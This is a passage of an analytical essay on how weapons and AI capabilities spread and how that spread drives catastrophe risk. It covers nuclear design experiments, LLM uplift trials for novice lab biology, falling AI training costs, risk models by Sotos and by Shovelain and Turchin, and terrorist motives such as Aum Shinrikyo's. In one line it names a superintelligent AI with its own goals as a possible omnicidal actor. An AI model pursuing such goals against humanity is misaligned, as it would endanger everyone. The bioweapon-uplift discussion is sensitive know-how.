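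The physicists chose a plutonium bomb over a simpler uranium one, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers later pointed out that a real government might have preferred quick results. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, Dobson and Selden had a final design. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an airplane or a truck, and the design was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, told them that the bomb would have produced an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

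They had needed far fewer people than Los Alamos. They attributed this to two advantages: they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and scientists had published a great deal about explosives, reactors and nuclear physics since 1945.

The experiment measured only the difficulty of designing a bomb. Nobody built it or had to produce the plutonium. A cost estimate in the project's report put the plutonium plants at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the pay of several hundred people, and listed plutonium as the major expense. The three physicists were also not typical. When asked whether any three could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not, because Livermore selected its staff strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

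Livermore's own history shows that a working bomb takes more than a good design on paper. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to all of Los Alamos's documents, but their first two tests still failed badly. One of the explosions did not knock down the tower that held the device. The tests failed partly because the designers were trying new materials and methods, which Dobson and Selden never had to make work.

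### How many states have built the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By the end of that decade, six countries had tested a nuclear explosive, and a seventh, Israel, was widely thought to have weapons. South Africa later built a small arsenal and gave it up, and Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear explosives. In about eighty years, ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nine have them now.

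Iraq and Libya both tried and failed. Libya arranged to buy a complete production system from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. The Libyans would have depended on Khan for the skills to run it.

The success rate of nuclear weapons programs is hard to calculate because programs are secret and "trying" can mean anything from a few studies to a full set of factories. Difficulty is also only part of the reason there are so few nuclear states, since many countries with advanced industries and nuclear power stations have chosen not to build a bomb. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky thought that proliferation would stop only if nations could be persuaded that they were safer without nuclear weapons.

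### Biology and the question of skill

The know-how for making biological weapons may be getting easier to acquire while nuclear know-how fades. *The trouble with replication*, a *Nature* editorial on tacit knowledge, reports that British researchers see the reverse of "uninvention" happening in biology. The best-known sign is the recreation of viruses from published genetic sequences. American scientists announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus this way, and in 2005 others recreated the 1918 flu virus.

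Highly experienced laboratories did this work, so it shows what experts could do with public information. Amateurs have done much worse. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo both failed in their anthrax programs. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than al-Qaeda, but it grew a vaccine strain that was harmless to people. Lack of skill may not have been the only obstacle, since al-Qaeda was also short of money and time.

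Researchers still disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, calls it significant for people without training, but cites an analysis arguing that others overstate it. The review also describes a study in which novices using large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The study used eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks that people could do at a computer.

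*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models also help at the laboratory bench. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked individually on five harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol, and they had to work out which materials to use. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

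The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The models may have helped a little on single tasks. In cell culture (growing living cells), 68.8% of people succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Those who succeeded with the models also finished about six days sooner. The group with models got further on average in every task, even when its members did not finish.

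Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues decided afterward to combine the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could also reduce success, though the model gives an 85.5% probability of some benefit.

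The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would complete the central tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

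The participants' experiences explain some of the result. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not recognize a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because careful handwork is easier to learn by watching someone do it. However, even without AI, participants succeeded at cell culture more often than the researchers expected. The researchers had thought it would be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, so tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier for some tasks than for others.

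Real conditions would be harder in some ways and easier in others. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But the participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for advice. The models are also old. Participants began with the systems available in June 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

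Newer models have had weaker tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological weapon on paper with the help of either Beam, the company's own model, or Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model gives material help, but it also reports that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant was an outlier. A trial this small could easily miss a real effect, and it included no laboratory work. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

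### AI and the falling cost of a fixed capability

A trained AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb. Developers train a model by using a large cluster of computers to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who obtains the weights needs only suitable computers to run the model, without the training data or the engineers' experience. Soviet engineers still had years of work to do after they received Fuchs's papers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

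A follower who trains a new model from scratch also has an easier task than the first developer did. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy analyst Helen Toner points out that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching a particular level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it.

The second cost falls because chips get cheaper for the same computing power and because researchers find training methods that need less computation. In simplified form,

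cost = computation needed ÷ computation per dollar.

As an invented example, suppose the first model with some ability costs $100 million to train. If the computation needed to reach that ability halves every year, and a dollar buys 50% more computation each year, the cost falls to a third each year and is about $1.2 million after four years. If the leading developer meanwhile triples its spending every year, its newest model costs $8.1 billion by then. A small company could now afford to reproduce the original ability, though someone who looked only at the newest models would think AI was getting harder to make.

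Toner writes that something that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. She puts the lag between the best private models and openly available equivalents at months or years. She illustrates the fall in cost with a rough diagram rather than measurements, so her argument gives better support for the direction of the change than for its speed.

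Toner shows why this difference matters for policy by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking. Inspectors could have started by watching a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner thinks AI does, so attempts to keep a fixed capability from spreading will become more intrusive and less effective each year. She supports temporarily delaying the spread to give defenders time to prepare, but thinks limits on who can build the largest clusters are more realistic because they target the frontier.

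Toner's argument concerns the cost of the AI, which is only part of the cost of doing harm with it. She judged that models which help novices create known pathogens were already clearly in sight, citing OpenAI's statement, based on its own biology evaluations, that its models were close to giving meaningful help of this kind. But in the laboratory, Hong and colleagues found at most a modest benefit from models of about the same period. A model can become cheap long before its advice is good enough to replace hands-on laboratory skill, and until then, falling prices will add fewer capable actors than they otherwise would.

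### Material, skill and computation

How quickly a nuclear weapon can be built depends mainly on how quickly the plutonium or enriched uranium can be obtained. Making either material has usually cost far more than designing the bomb, needed far more people and been much harder to hide. If a government or terrorist group could buy the material illegally, the remaining obstacle would be the skill to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a crude bomb might need little skill, but no one is known to have tried to build one from illegally bought material.

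In biology, skill seems to matter more. Most of the novices in Boston failed even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA are trying to make materials an obstacle as well.

Computation limits how fast anyone can train an AI model, but it matters much less to someone who only downloads one. Computation gets cheaper without any effort by the follower, because the whole computer industry is working to lower its price. A government that wants experienced bomb designers, by contrast, has to spend years training them or hire them from elsewhere.

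The obstacle to copying a technology can change. PCR once required an unusually skilled technician and now requires a machine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites systems in which a language model plans and carries out physical experiments. If such systems became reliable and cheap enough for novices to use for difficult laboratory work, the pace of copying in biology would depend much more on the price of computation and equipment, and much less on the time needed to train people.

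## From the number of people able to the probability of catastrophe

As a technology gets easier to copy, more people can make it, and the chance grows that one of them will use it to cause a catastrophe. John Sotos published the simplest model of this relationship in a 2017 paper on biotechnology and the lifetime of civilizations. He wanted to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations when the galaxy has so many places where they could arise. He suggested that perhaps civilizations learn to engineer diseases before they learn to settle other stars, and hardly any survive the time in between.

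### Sotos's model

The model has two parameters. E is the number of people or groups able to end civilization with biotechnology, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. Each has a 1 − P chance of not doing it. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does it in a given year is (1 − P)^E, and the chance that civilization survives for y years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y).

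The exponent is the number of actor-years, so 10 people who have the ability for 30 years add as much risk as 300 people who have it for one year.

The median survival time is the number of years until C(y) falls to one half. When P is tiny, (1 − P)^(E × y) is almost the same as e^(−E × P × y), which falls to one half when E × P × y is about 0.693. The median is therefore about 0.7/(E × P) years. The mean lifetime is the area under the survival curve, which for e^(−E × P × y) is exactly 1/(E × P). Sotos's curve lies very slightly below that one, so his mean is slightly less than 1/(E × P). The mean is longer than the median because a few civilizations last a very long time.

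In the formula h ≈ N × p × q × s, Sotos's P corresponds to p, the attempt rate. His E corresponds to N, but counts only people whose attack would get past existing defences. Because E already accounts for defences and every use in his model succeeds, q and s are in effect 1. If E instead counted everyone able to make an attempt, and only one attempt in twenty ended in catastrophe, the median time to catastrophe would be twenty times 0.7/(E × P).

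To estimate E, Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and counted 179,765 people who had written at least five papers on genetics. Nobody has measured P. If it is 10⁻⁷, or one chance in ten million per person per year, E × P is about 0.018, which gives a yearly risk of 1.8% and a median survival time of about 39 years. If P is 10⁻⁸, the median is about 390 years. These figures assume that E never changes. If E grows by 2% a year, the median of 390 years falls to about 110, but the median of 39 years falls only to about 29 because E has less time to grow.

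After 80 median lifetimes, the fraction of civilizations still alive is (1/2)⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. A survival rate this low would be enough to empty any galaxy if every civilization develops this kind of biotechnology before it spreads to other stars.

Joshua Cooper had made a similar argument in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He claimed that any species able to build rockets has computers good enough to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will do so almost immediately. Some individual would then design a pathogen that kills everyone. The number of people with access matters a great deal in this argument too, because one such individual is enough, however rare they are.

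### How falling cost adds actors

Sotos assumes that a civilization's biotechnology never gets cheaper. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, call this assumption unfounded because technological civilizations tend to change quickly. In their model, the price of dangerous equipment falls exponentially, and the number of people who can afford it grows exponentially.

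Some measurements from AI show how quickly prices can fall. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to sort a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. These figures imply that the price halved about every six or seven months.

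The amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled roughly every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed for the photograph task every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of the task about every six and a half months.

More and more actors can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call an "access effect". The largest developers can also do more with the same money, so they usually reach a new capability first. For any particular capability, N therefore tends to start small, with only a few rich organizations, and then grow.

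To get from price to number of people, Shovelain and Turchin use the distribution of wealth. Among the rich, wealth roughly follows a Pareto distribution, in which the number of people with more than a given amount falls as a power of that amount. For the United States they take the power to be 1.59. If people can afford a technology once their wealth passes some multiple of its price, then

number of buyers ∝ 1 ÷ price^1.59.

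Halving the price multiplies the number of buyers by 2^1.59, or about 3. A tenfold price drop, like the one Mosaic claimed for GPT-3, would multiply that number by about 39.

The rule works only while the price is high enough to exclude nearly everyone. Nearly everyone who knew how to train a program like the photograph program in 2017 could already afford to spend $1,000 on it, so the later fall in price added few people able to do so. The rule would have predicted more than 4,000 times as many buyers at $5 as at $1,000.

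People who can afford a technology may still lack the skill to use it. Pilz and colleagues note that training a large model is a difficult engineering task that takes talented researchers. In the Boston trial, most novices failed at laboratory work even though they paid nothing for the equipment. Where skill is the main obstacle, N will grow more slowly than the number of buyers. But N can also grow much faster than we would predict from prices, for example when a developer releases a model's weights.

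Shovelain and Turchin's evidence for exponential growth is weaker than their formula. They point to the falling price of genome sequencing and to enrolments in machine-learning courses, which they say grew about tenfold a year from 2015. But sequencing only reads DNA, and someone who can read a genome may be unable to build one. Most people who enrol in a machine-learning course never build anything dangerous.

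### The "dangerous decade"

Shovelain and Turchin conclude that total risk goes from negligible to overwhelming within a few doublings of technological capability. They estimate that capability doubles about every two years, so most of the danger would fall within a single "dangerous decade", which could begin as early as the 2020s. They stopped work on the paper in 2018 and later posted it online as an unfinished draft. The central idea still holds, as claimed in a note posted with the draft, but several of the numbers need correcting.

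In the draft, the number of actors after t years is a × e^(kt), where a is the number at the start and k is the growth rate. Each actor has a yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe. This p already includes the chance that an attempt succeeds, so it covers p × q × s in the formula for the yearly risk. To find the cumulative risk, one adds up the actor-years. From the start until year T they come to

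(a ÷ k) × (e^(kT) − 1),

and the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−p × actor-years).

The draft gives a correct equation, which multiplies together the chances of surviving each year. But its graph and table use a shortcut that multiplies the elapsed time by the number of actors at the end. This treats everyone who has the technology in year 20 as if they had it from year 0. In an unresolved comment beside the shortcut, one of the writers asks why they can't just put the growing number into Sotos's formula. That doesn't work because most of the actors got the technology recently. At the draft's growth rate, the shortcut overstates the number of actor-years about tenfold by year 20.

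The draft also has a mistake in the growth rate. The stated doubling time for the number of actors is two years, but the draft uses k = 0.5, which gives 1.39 years. A two-year doubling time needs a k of about 0.35.

The table below recomputes the cumulative risk with the draft's other assumptions, a single actor at the start and p = 10⁻⁵.

| | Shortcut, k = 0.5 | Correct sum, k = 0.5 | Correct sum, doubling every two years |
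|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Year 14 | 14% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Year 18 | 77% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Year 22 | over 99.9% | 70% | 5.7% |
| Year 26 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 21% |
| Year 30 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 61% |
| Risk reaches 50% | about year 17 | about year 21 | about year 29 |

The median date is when the actor-years reach 0.693/p, or about 69,000 for this p. Correcting the sum moves that date back by about four years, and correcting the doubling time moves it back another eight.

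The Pareto rule would more than undo the second correction. If the price halves every two years and each halving triples the number of buyers, k is about 0.55, slightly more than the draft's 0.5, and the median date is around year 19. Shovelain and Turchin describe the rule but leave it out of their graph.

The corrected model still supports the idea of a dangerous decade. If N has already been growing for a while, the cumulative risk takes about six doublings of N to climb from 5% to 95%. That is about 12 years if N doubles every two years, and about 8 years at the draft's rate. The values of a and p determine when the climb begins, but have almost no effect on how long it takes.

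Another error hides how much difference growth in the number of actors makes. For a world where that number stays at 100, the draft's table gives a cumulative risk of 95% after 100 doublings of technology elsewhere. The formula gives 9.5%, so the table probably has a misplaced decimal point. The draft's text correctly states that this world would take about 3,000 years to reach 95%.

### What grows exponentially

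Shovelain and Turchin claim in their summary that the probability of catastrophe grows at least double-exponentially. A double exponential has an exponential in its exponent, so its doubling time keeps shrinking, whereas an ordinary exponential's stays constant.

The cumulative risk, by contrast, grows roughly as an ordinary exponential while it is small, because it almost equals p times the number of actor-years, which grows exponentially. In the last column of the table, the risk rises from 0.4% to 1.5% to 5.7%, about fourfold every four years, or doubling every two. After that its growth slows, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

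The chance of survival falls double-exponentially, since it equals e raised to minus an exponentially growing number. The body of the draft gets this right, and aptly compares the model to human ageing. An adult's yearly risk of death grows roughly exponentially with age, so the fraction of a generation still alive drops very steeply in old age.

The difference affects how much warning people would get. If risk grew double-exponentially from the start, people could infer little about next year's risk from a small risk this year. With ordinary exponential growth, someone who knew N, p and the doubling time could predict the steep rise years ahead, but nobody knows p.

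Shovelain and Turchin also try a version in which the technology itself becomes more dangerous, so p grows as well. Catastrophe then goes from unlikely to nearly certain in less than three years. It happens this fast because of the equation they chose for p, which raises one actor's yearly probability from less than 0.02% to about 37% over the same period. Shortly afterwards p passes 100%, which is impossible, and someone asks in a comment on the draft whether they should prevent this. They give no evidence that any technology becomes deadlier at this rate.

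The total risk from several independent technologies is 1 minus the product of the chances of surviving each one. If four technologies each carry a 30% risk, the chance of surviving all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the total risk is 76%. The draft leaves open whether adding the cumulative risks is enough, but that would give an impossible 120% here. One can also add the hazards and then convert the sum to a probability.

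*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long countries can keep up an agreement to restrain AI, takes the second route. In its main scenario without restraint, the risk of catastrophe is 75%. This corresponds to an accumulated hazard of about 1.39, which can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. State risk and transition risk each contribute half of that hazard, and either half alone would give a 50% risk.

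### Do the actors behave independently, and alike?

Sotos, like Shovelain and Turchin, assumes that actors' decisions are independent of one another. In practice, attempts may cluster, for example if wars or fashionable ideologies push many people to act in the same year. For the same average number of attempts, clustering leaves more years with none, so the chance of at least one attempt by a given date is lower than the formula implies. But if one attempt inspires others, the average also rises, and the total risk can go up.

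Accidents suggest that models are too optimistic when they assume independence. Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear power station with fault trees, which break an accident down into smaller failures and combine their probabilities. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares losses predicted in this way with the historical record and finds the predictions significantly too low. It argues that even the best analysis struggles with cascades, in which one failure sets off the next. Its evidence concerns accidents in complex systems, so it bears more on p and s for a laboratory or a nuclear arsenal than on the decisions of lone attackers.

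The models also use the same P for everyone. If everyone's P is small, this doesn't distort the total risk in any one year, because the total depends only on the average. But a single person with a P near 1 adds as much risk as ten million people at 10⁻⁷. A few people can therefore account for most of the risk even when the average P is low.

Over many years, the risk depends heavily on how people differ in their willingness to use such a weapon. If one person in a million would use it within a year of getting it, and nobody else ever would, the risk among 179,765 able people is about 16% in the first year. If that year passes safely, only newcomers can be dangerous. With 3% of the able people retiring and being replaced each year, the risk is then about 0.5% a year, which brings the total over a century to about 51%. Sotos's formula with a P of one in a million would instead give a risk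 of 16% every year, a median time to catastrophe of less than four years, and almost no chance of avoiding one for a century.

In this example the risk depends on how many people gain access each year, not on how many already have it. The distinction matters a lot when N is stable, but less in Shovelain and Turchin's scenario, because if N doubles every two years, half of the actors who have the technology at any time got it within the previous two years.

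Uncertainty about P itself makes a similar difference. If P is equally likely to be 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹, putting the average of the two into Sotos's formula gives a 60% risk over a century. Calculating the risk for each value and then averaging the two risks gives 43%. The second method is correct because P has a single true value, which may be the lower one.

### Who counts as able

The number of authors is a poor measure of E. Writing five papers on genetics does not show that someone can make a pathogen that would end civilization. Many geneticists work only with data or study inherited diseases, and even an expert in viruses may lack the hands-on skill to make one. Possibly nobody can make one yet, in which case the creation threshold for such a weapon lies in the future and E is zero.

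A count based on publications can also be too low. It misses skilled technicians and scientists in secret government programs, who may never publish. Better tools could also give the ability to people who have never worked in genetics. On the other hand, if the job takes a team of five, the risk depends less on the number of possible teams than on the chance that five willing people find each other, which is presumably much smaller than the chance that one person is willing.

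Suppose that only one author in a hundred is really able. With E constant and P at 10⁻⁷, the median survival time increases from 39 years to about 3,900. If E grows by 2% a year, the median increases only from 29 years to about 220. Overestimating how many people are able today therefore matters less if that number keeps growing.

The world's survival since 2017 rules out very little. If 180,000 people had been able all that time and P were 10⁻⁵, the yearly risk would have been over 80%, and nine years without a catastrophe would have been almost impossible. At 10⁻⁷, the risk over all nine years would have been only about 15%. Even the evidence against 10⁻⁵ is weaker than these figures suggest, because nobody could have observed a failure of civilization.

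One way to avoid counting people at all is to ask forecasters for the risk directly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) divides the years to 2100 into a safer period and a later, more dangerous "time of perils", when people can use advanced biology to do much more harm. It then multiplies the yearly chances of survival across both periods:

chance of no catastrophe = (1 − first yearly risk)^(years in the first period) × (1 − second yearly risk)^(years in the second).

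In this calculation, a catastrophe is a disease that kills at least 10% of humanity. Of the pandemics that kill at least 1% of humanity, some fraction go on to kill at least 10%, and the paper adjusts that fraction to fit the forecasts. The best fit is 16% for the forecasts of superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction, and 12% for those of experts in the subject.

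This is the same arithmetic as Sotos's, with forecasts in place of E × P. It doesn't require a list of everyone able to make a pathogen, and the forecasters can take defences into account. But it doesn't show whether the risk rises because more people are able to make one, because each is more likely to act, or because attacks are harder to stop. It also depends on forecasters who have never been able to check their judgment against a catastrophe of this kind.

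### Growth matters more than the starting numbers

These models cannot predict when a catastrophe will happen, but they show why a very small p is not enough for safety. With 180,000 able people, keeping the yearly risk below 0.1% would require p × q × s to be less than about one in 180 million. Even if almost nobody wanted to use the technology, a screening system that missed only a tiny fraction of dangerous people could fail with so many people to screen.

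When N is constant, cutting p tenfold makes the median survival time ten times as long. When N grows exponentially, the same cut adds only a fixed delay, because N grows tenfold in a little more than three doublings. Shovelain and Turchin noticed this in their graph, where a p ten times smaller moved the whole curve by about five years. If N doubled exactly every two years, the delay would be between six and seven years.

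Slowing the growth of N delays the median date more than cutting p does. In the corrected model, cutting p tenfold moves the median date from year 29 to about year 36, while making N double every four years instead of every two moves it to about year 54. This comparison assumes that N keeps growing at the same rate, but a real technology might spread quickly at first and then slow as fewer interested people remain.

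N cannot exceed the number of people in the world, so it can't grow forever. Whether that limit helps depends on p. If p is 10⁻⁵, the cumulative risk passes 50% when N is only about 24,000, so the limit comes far too late. If p is 10⁻¹⁰, N would have to reach about 2.4 billion before the risk passed 50%, and for almost any technology that takes skill or money, N would stop growing long before that.

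## Who would use it, and how far counterterrorism can stop them

The attempt rate, p, covers several kinds of events. Someone may cause a catastrophe by accident. A government may use the technology in a war, or a terrorist group may use it for a political aim. A few people may want to use it to kill everyone. Police and intelligence agencies can do a lot to prevent some of these events and almost nothing to prevent others.

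Torres thinks that far more people might destroy humanity by mistake than would do it on purpose. Experts make mistakes too. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated that their new hydrogen bomb would yield about six megatons. Bostrom recounts that it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Counterterrorism cannot prevent errors like this, which call for better checks and safer procedures.

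Governments hold the most destructive weapons, but nearly all of them want to survive, so the threat of retaliation can deter them. They could still strike first out of fear of each other, and diplomacy does more than policing to reduce that fear.

Terrorists with political aims also need survivors, because they want someone to give in to them or to live under their rule. Torres points out that al-Qaeda wants to change humanity, not end it, and that even suicide bombers die for a group they hope will outlive them. These terrorists could still do more damage than they intended, for instance by releasing a contagious disease that spread back to their own supporters.

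### People who would want everyone dead

To work out who would cause extinction on purpose, Torres imagines a world in which every citizen has access to a "doomsday button". Anyone who knowingly pressed it would have to be both suicidal and "omnicidal", meaning they wanted every other human to die too. People with less extreme motives might cause a lesser existential catastrophe. For example, someone could try to wreck industrial civilization permanently without wanting to kill anybody.

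Those who might press the button include environmental extremists, apocalyptic believers and a superintelligent AI with its own goals. Torres worries especially about "idiosyncratic actors", people with a private grudge, because they are probably the most common type. In 1999 two students at Columbine High School in Colorado killed 13 people and then themselves. Their propane bombs, which failed to explode, could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. In 2004 a Colorado welder, Marvin Heemeyer, armored a bulldozer and flattened several buildings in a town that had fined him over a zoning dispute. He shot himself, and nobody else died. Torres thinks the Columbine killers would have pressed the button, and that people like Heemeyer have done limited damage only because they had limited means.

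That is a guess about two dead teenagers, and the button example leaves out most of the work of building a weapon. A real weapon would take months or years of patient effort, during which an angry person might calm down, give up or attract attention. Probably far more people would press a button than would build a weapon.

In another way, the test is too strict. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes a radical environmental group called RISE, which wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Its members planned to survive, so they would fail Torres's test for extinction. But if they had killed nearly everyone else, they might not have survived either.

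Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would want to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or a private belief system. They take some comfort from the difficulty of the task, which for now is much harder for one person than for a group. A group needs a shared reason, and few ideologies provide one. Some groups believe that the world is corrupt and that destroying it will bring about a better one. Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. Strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters above all else, could also imply that ending all life would be a kindness, though Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has openly adopted it.

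This suggests that the yearly probability Sotos called P depends on how many people an attack requires, though it isn't enough to estimate P. If one person could carry out an attack alone, the rarity of shared omnicidal beliefs would no longer offer protection.

### Three routes for terrorists

The most obvious way terrorists could threaten humanity is an "existential attack." Kallenborn and Ackerman think engineered microbes are the only existing weapon that terrorists could even plausibly use for this on their own, because microbes reproduce and contagious ones spread by themselves. Experts disagree about whether terrorists could ever make one deadly enough. Terrorists could not plausibly collect enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, but they might trick nuclear-armed states into fighting each other, for example by staging an attack and blaming a rival. That would work only during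 a crisis, and only if the leaders on both sides reacted as the terrorists hoped.

Terrorists could also spoil someone else's attempt to prevent a catastrophe. If astronomers found that an asteroid large enough to kill everyone was heading for Earth, a sympathizer inside the space agency could sabotage the mission to deflect it. Sabotage like this might take little skill, but it works only at the right moment, when there is no time for another attempt. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, for example, governments could hold another a few weeks later.

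The third route, "systemic harm", is unintended. A terrorist group might kill many people with an engineered pathogen, and frightened governments might then ban much of the research in that field. If a worse pandemic later arose naturally, scientists would lack the tools to fight it. A large attack could also draw money and attention away from other dangers for years, as the attacks of September 11, 2001 did in the United States. A government might also hastily remove the safeguards from a powerful AI system to hunt down the terrorists.

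Spoiling and systemic harm fit awkwardly into N × p × q × s because they make other dangers harder to stop or survive, rather than adding attempts of their own. They therefore raise q and s for risks that may have nothing to do with terrorism.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". The routes to such harm that require little ability depend heavily on luck, while the least chancy ones require abilities far beyond those of a typical terrorist organization, and beyond even those of one with a state sponsor. This conclusion is a judgment rather than a calculation, and they call their comparison of the routes preliminary. They expect the likelihood to change as technology advances, and AI is one of the developments they say could lower the barriers considerably.

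### Will future attackers resemble past ones?

Biological attacks by individuals and small groups have so far killed few people. The deadliest, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed five. By comparison, the attacks of September 11 killed about 3,000, and natural pandemics have killed tens of millions.

But this record includes only people who thought a limited attack was worthwhile. Someone who believes that animals, or the planet, would be better off without humans might see no point in killing five people or 3,000, because that would add to the suffering in the world without bringing the goal any closer. Such a person would not appear in the record until a technology existed that could kill everyone. They might also be more dangerous than a typical terrorist if their conviction that they were doing right kept them working carefully and secretly for years.

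An obvious weakness of this argument is that no historical record could count against it. Holding the belief in the abstract is also far from being willing to kill billions, and most radical environmentalists would regard human extinction as a disaster. Still, the argument is a good reason not to treat the number of past attacks as an upper limit on p for a new technology. A few apocalyptic groups have also been close enough to this type to show what they could do with the means they had.

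### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented of these groups. Shoko Asahara started it as a yoga school in the 1980s. Kallenborn and Ackerman recount that he became absorbed in apocalyptic literature and came to believe that Aum had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After failing to win seats in parliament in 1990, he and his followers sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes.

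Few terrorist groups have had better resources than Aum Shinrikyo. It had thousands of followers, including trained chemists, biologists and doctors, as well as its own laboratories and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its legal status as a religion also made the authorities reluctant to interfere.

Aum's biological weapons failed anyway. The group tried more than once to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but as far as anyone knows these attacks harmed nobody. When members released a harmless strain of anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, neighbors complained about the smell, but nobody realized until years later that it had been an attack.

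Aum had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a case against the cult, and killed eight people. On March 20, 1995, they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They had made that batch in a hurry, and its quality was poor. Better sarin would probably have killed many more people, but it could not have threatened humanity, because a chemical does not reproduce.

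The police had several chances to stop the cult earlier. In November 1989 Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was preparing a case against the cult, along with his wife and baby son. The police treated the case as a disappearance, even though an Aum badge was found in the family's home. After the Matsumoto attack, the police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. In late 1994 investigators found chemical traces of sarin near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on New Year's Day. The police planned a large raid for March 22, but Aum learned that a raid was coming and attacked the subway on March 20.

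Aum had the intent and the money, and for more than five years the police did not interfere. The difficulty of the work was the main limit on the harm. In the formula, Aum never belonged to N, the actors able to cause an existential catastrophe, and q had little effect on the outcome. Cases like this become less reassuring as a technology gets easier to reproduce. Police pressure can also bring an attack forward, as it did at the end of Aum's campaign, although in this case the haste probably saved lives.

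### What counterterrorism can change

Governments can lower p before anyone acts by threatening punishment, settling some of the grievances that bring recruits to violent groups, and planting informers so that members stop trusting each other. They lower q by detecting and stopping an attempt under way. Some measures could count toward either. If the police arrest a group that is still talking, the arrest could be treated as preventing an attempt or as stopping one, but counting it under both p and q would exaggerate its effect.

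Bostrom argues that deterrence would not prevent the use of a sufficiently destructive technology, even if every culprit were certain to be caught, because people in the apocalyptic residual have nothing to lose.

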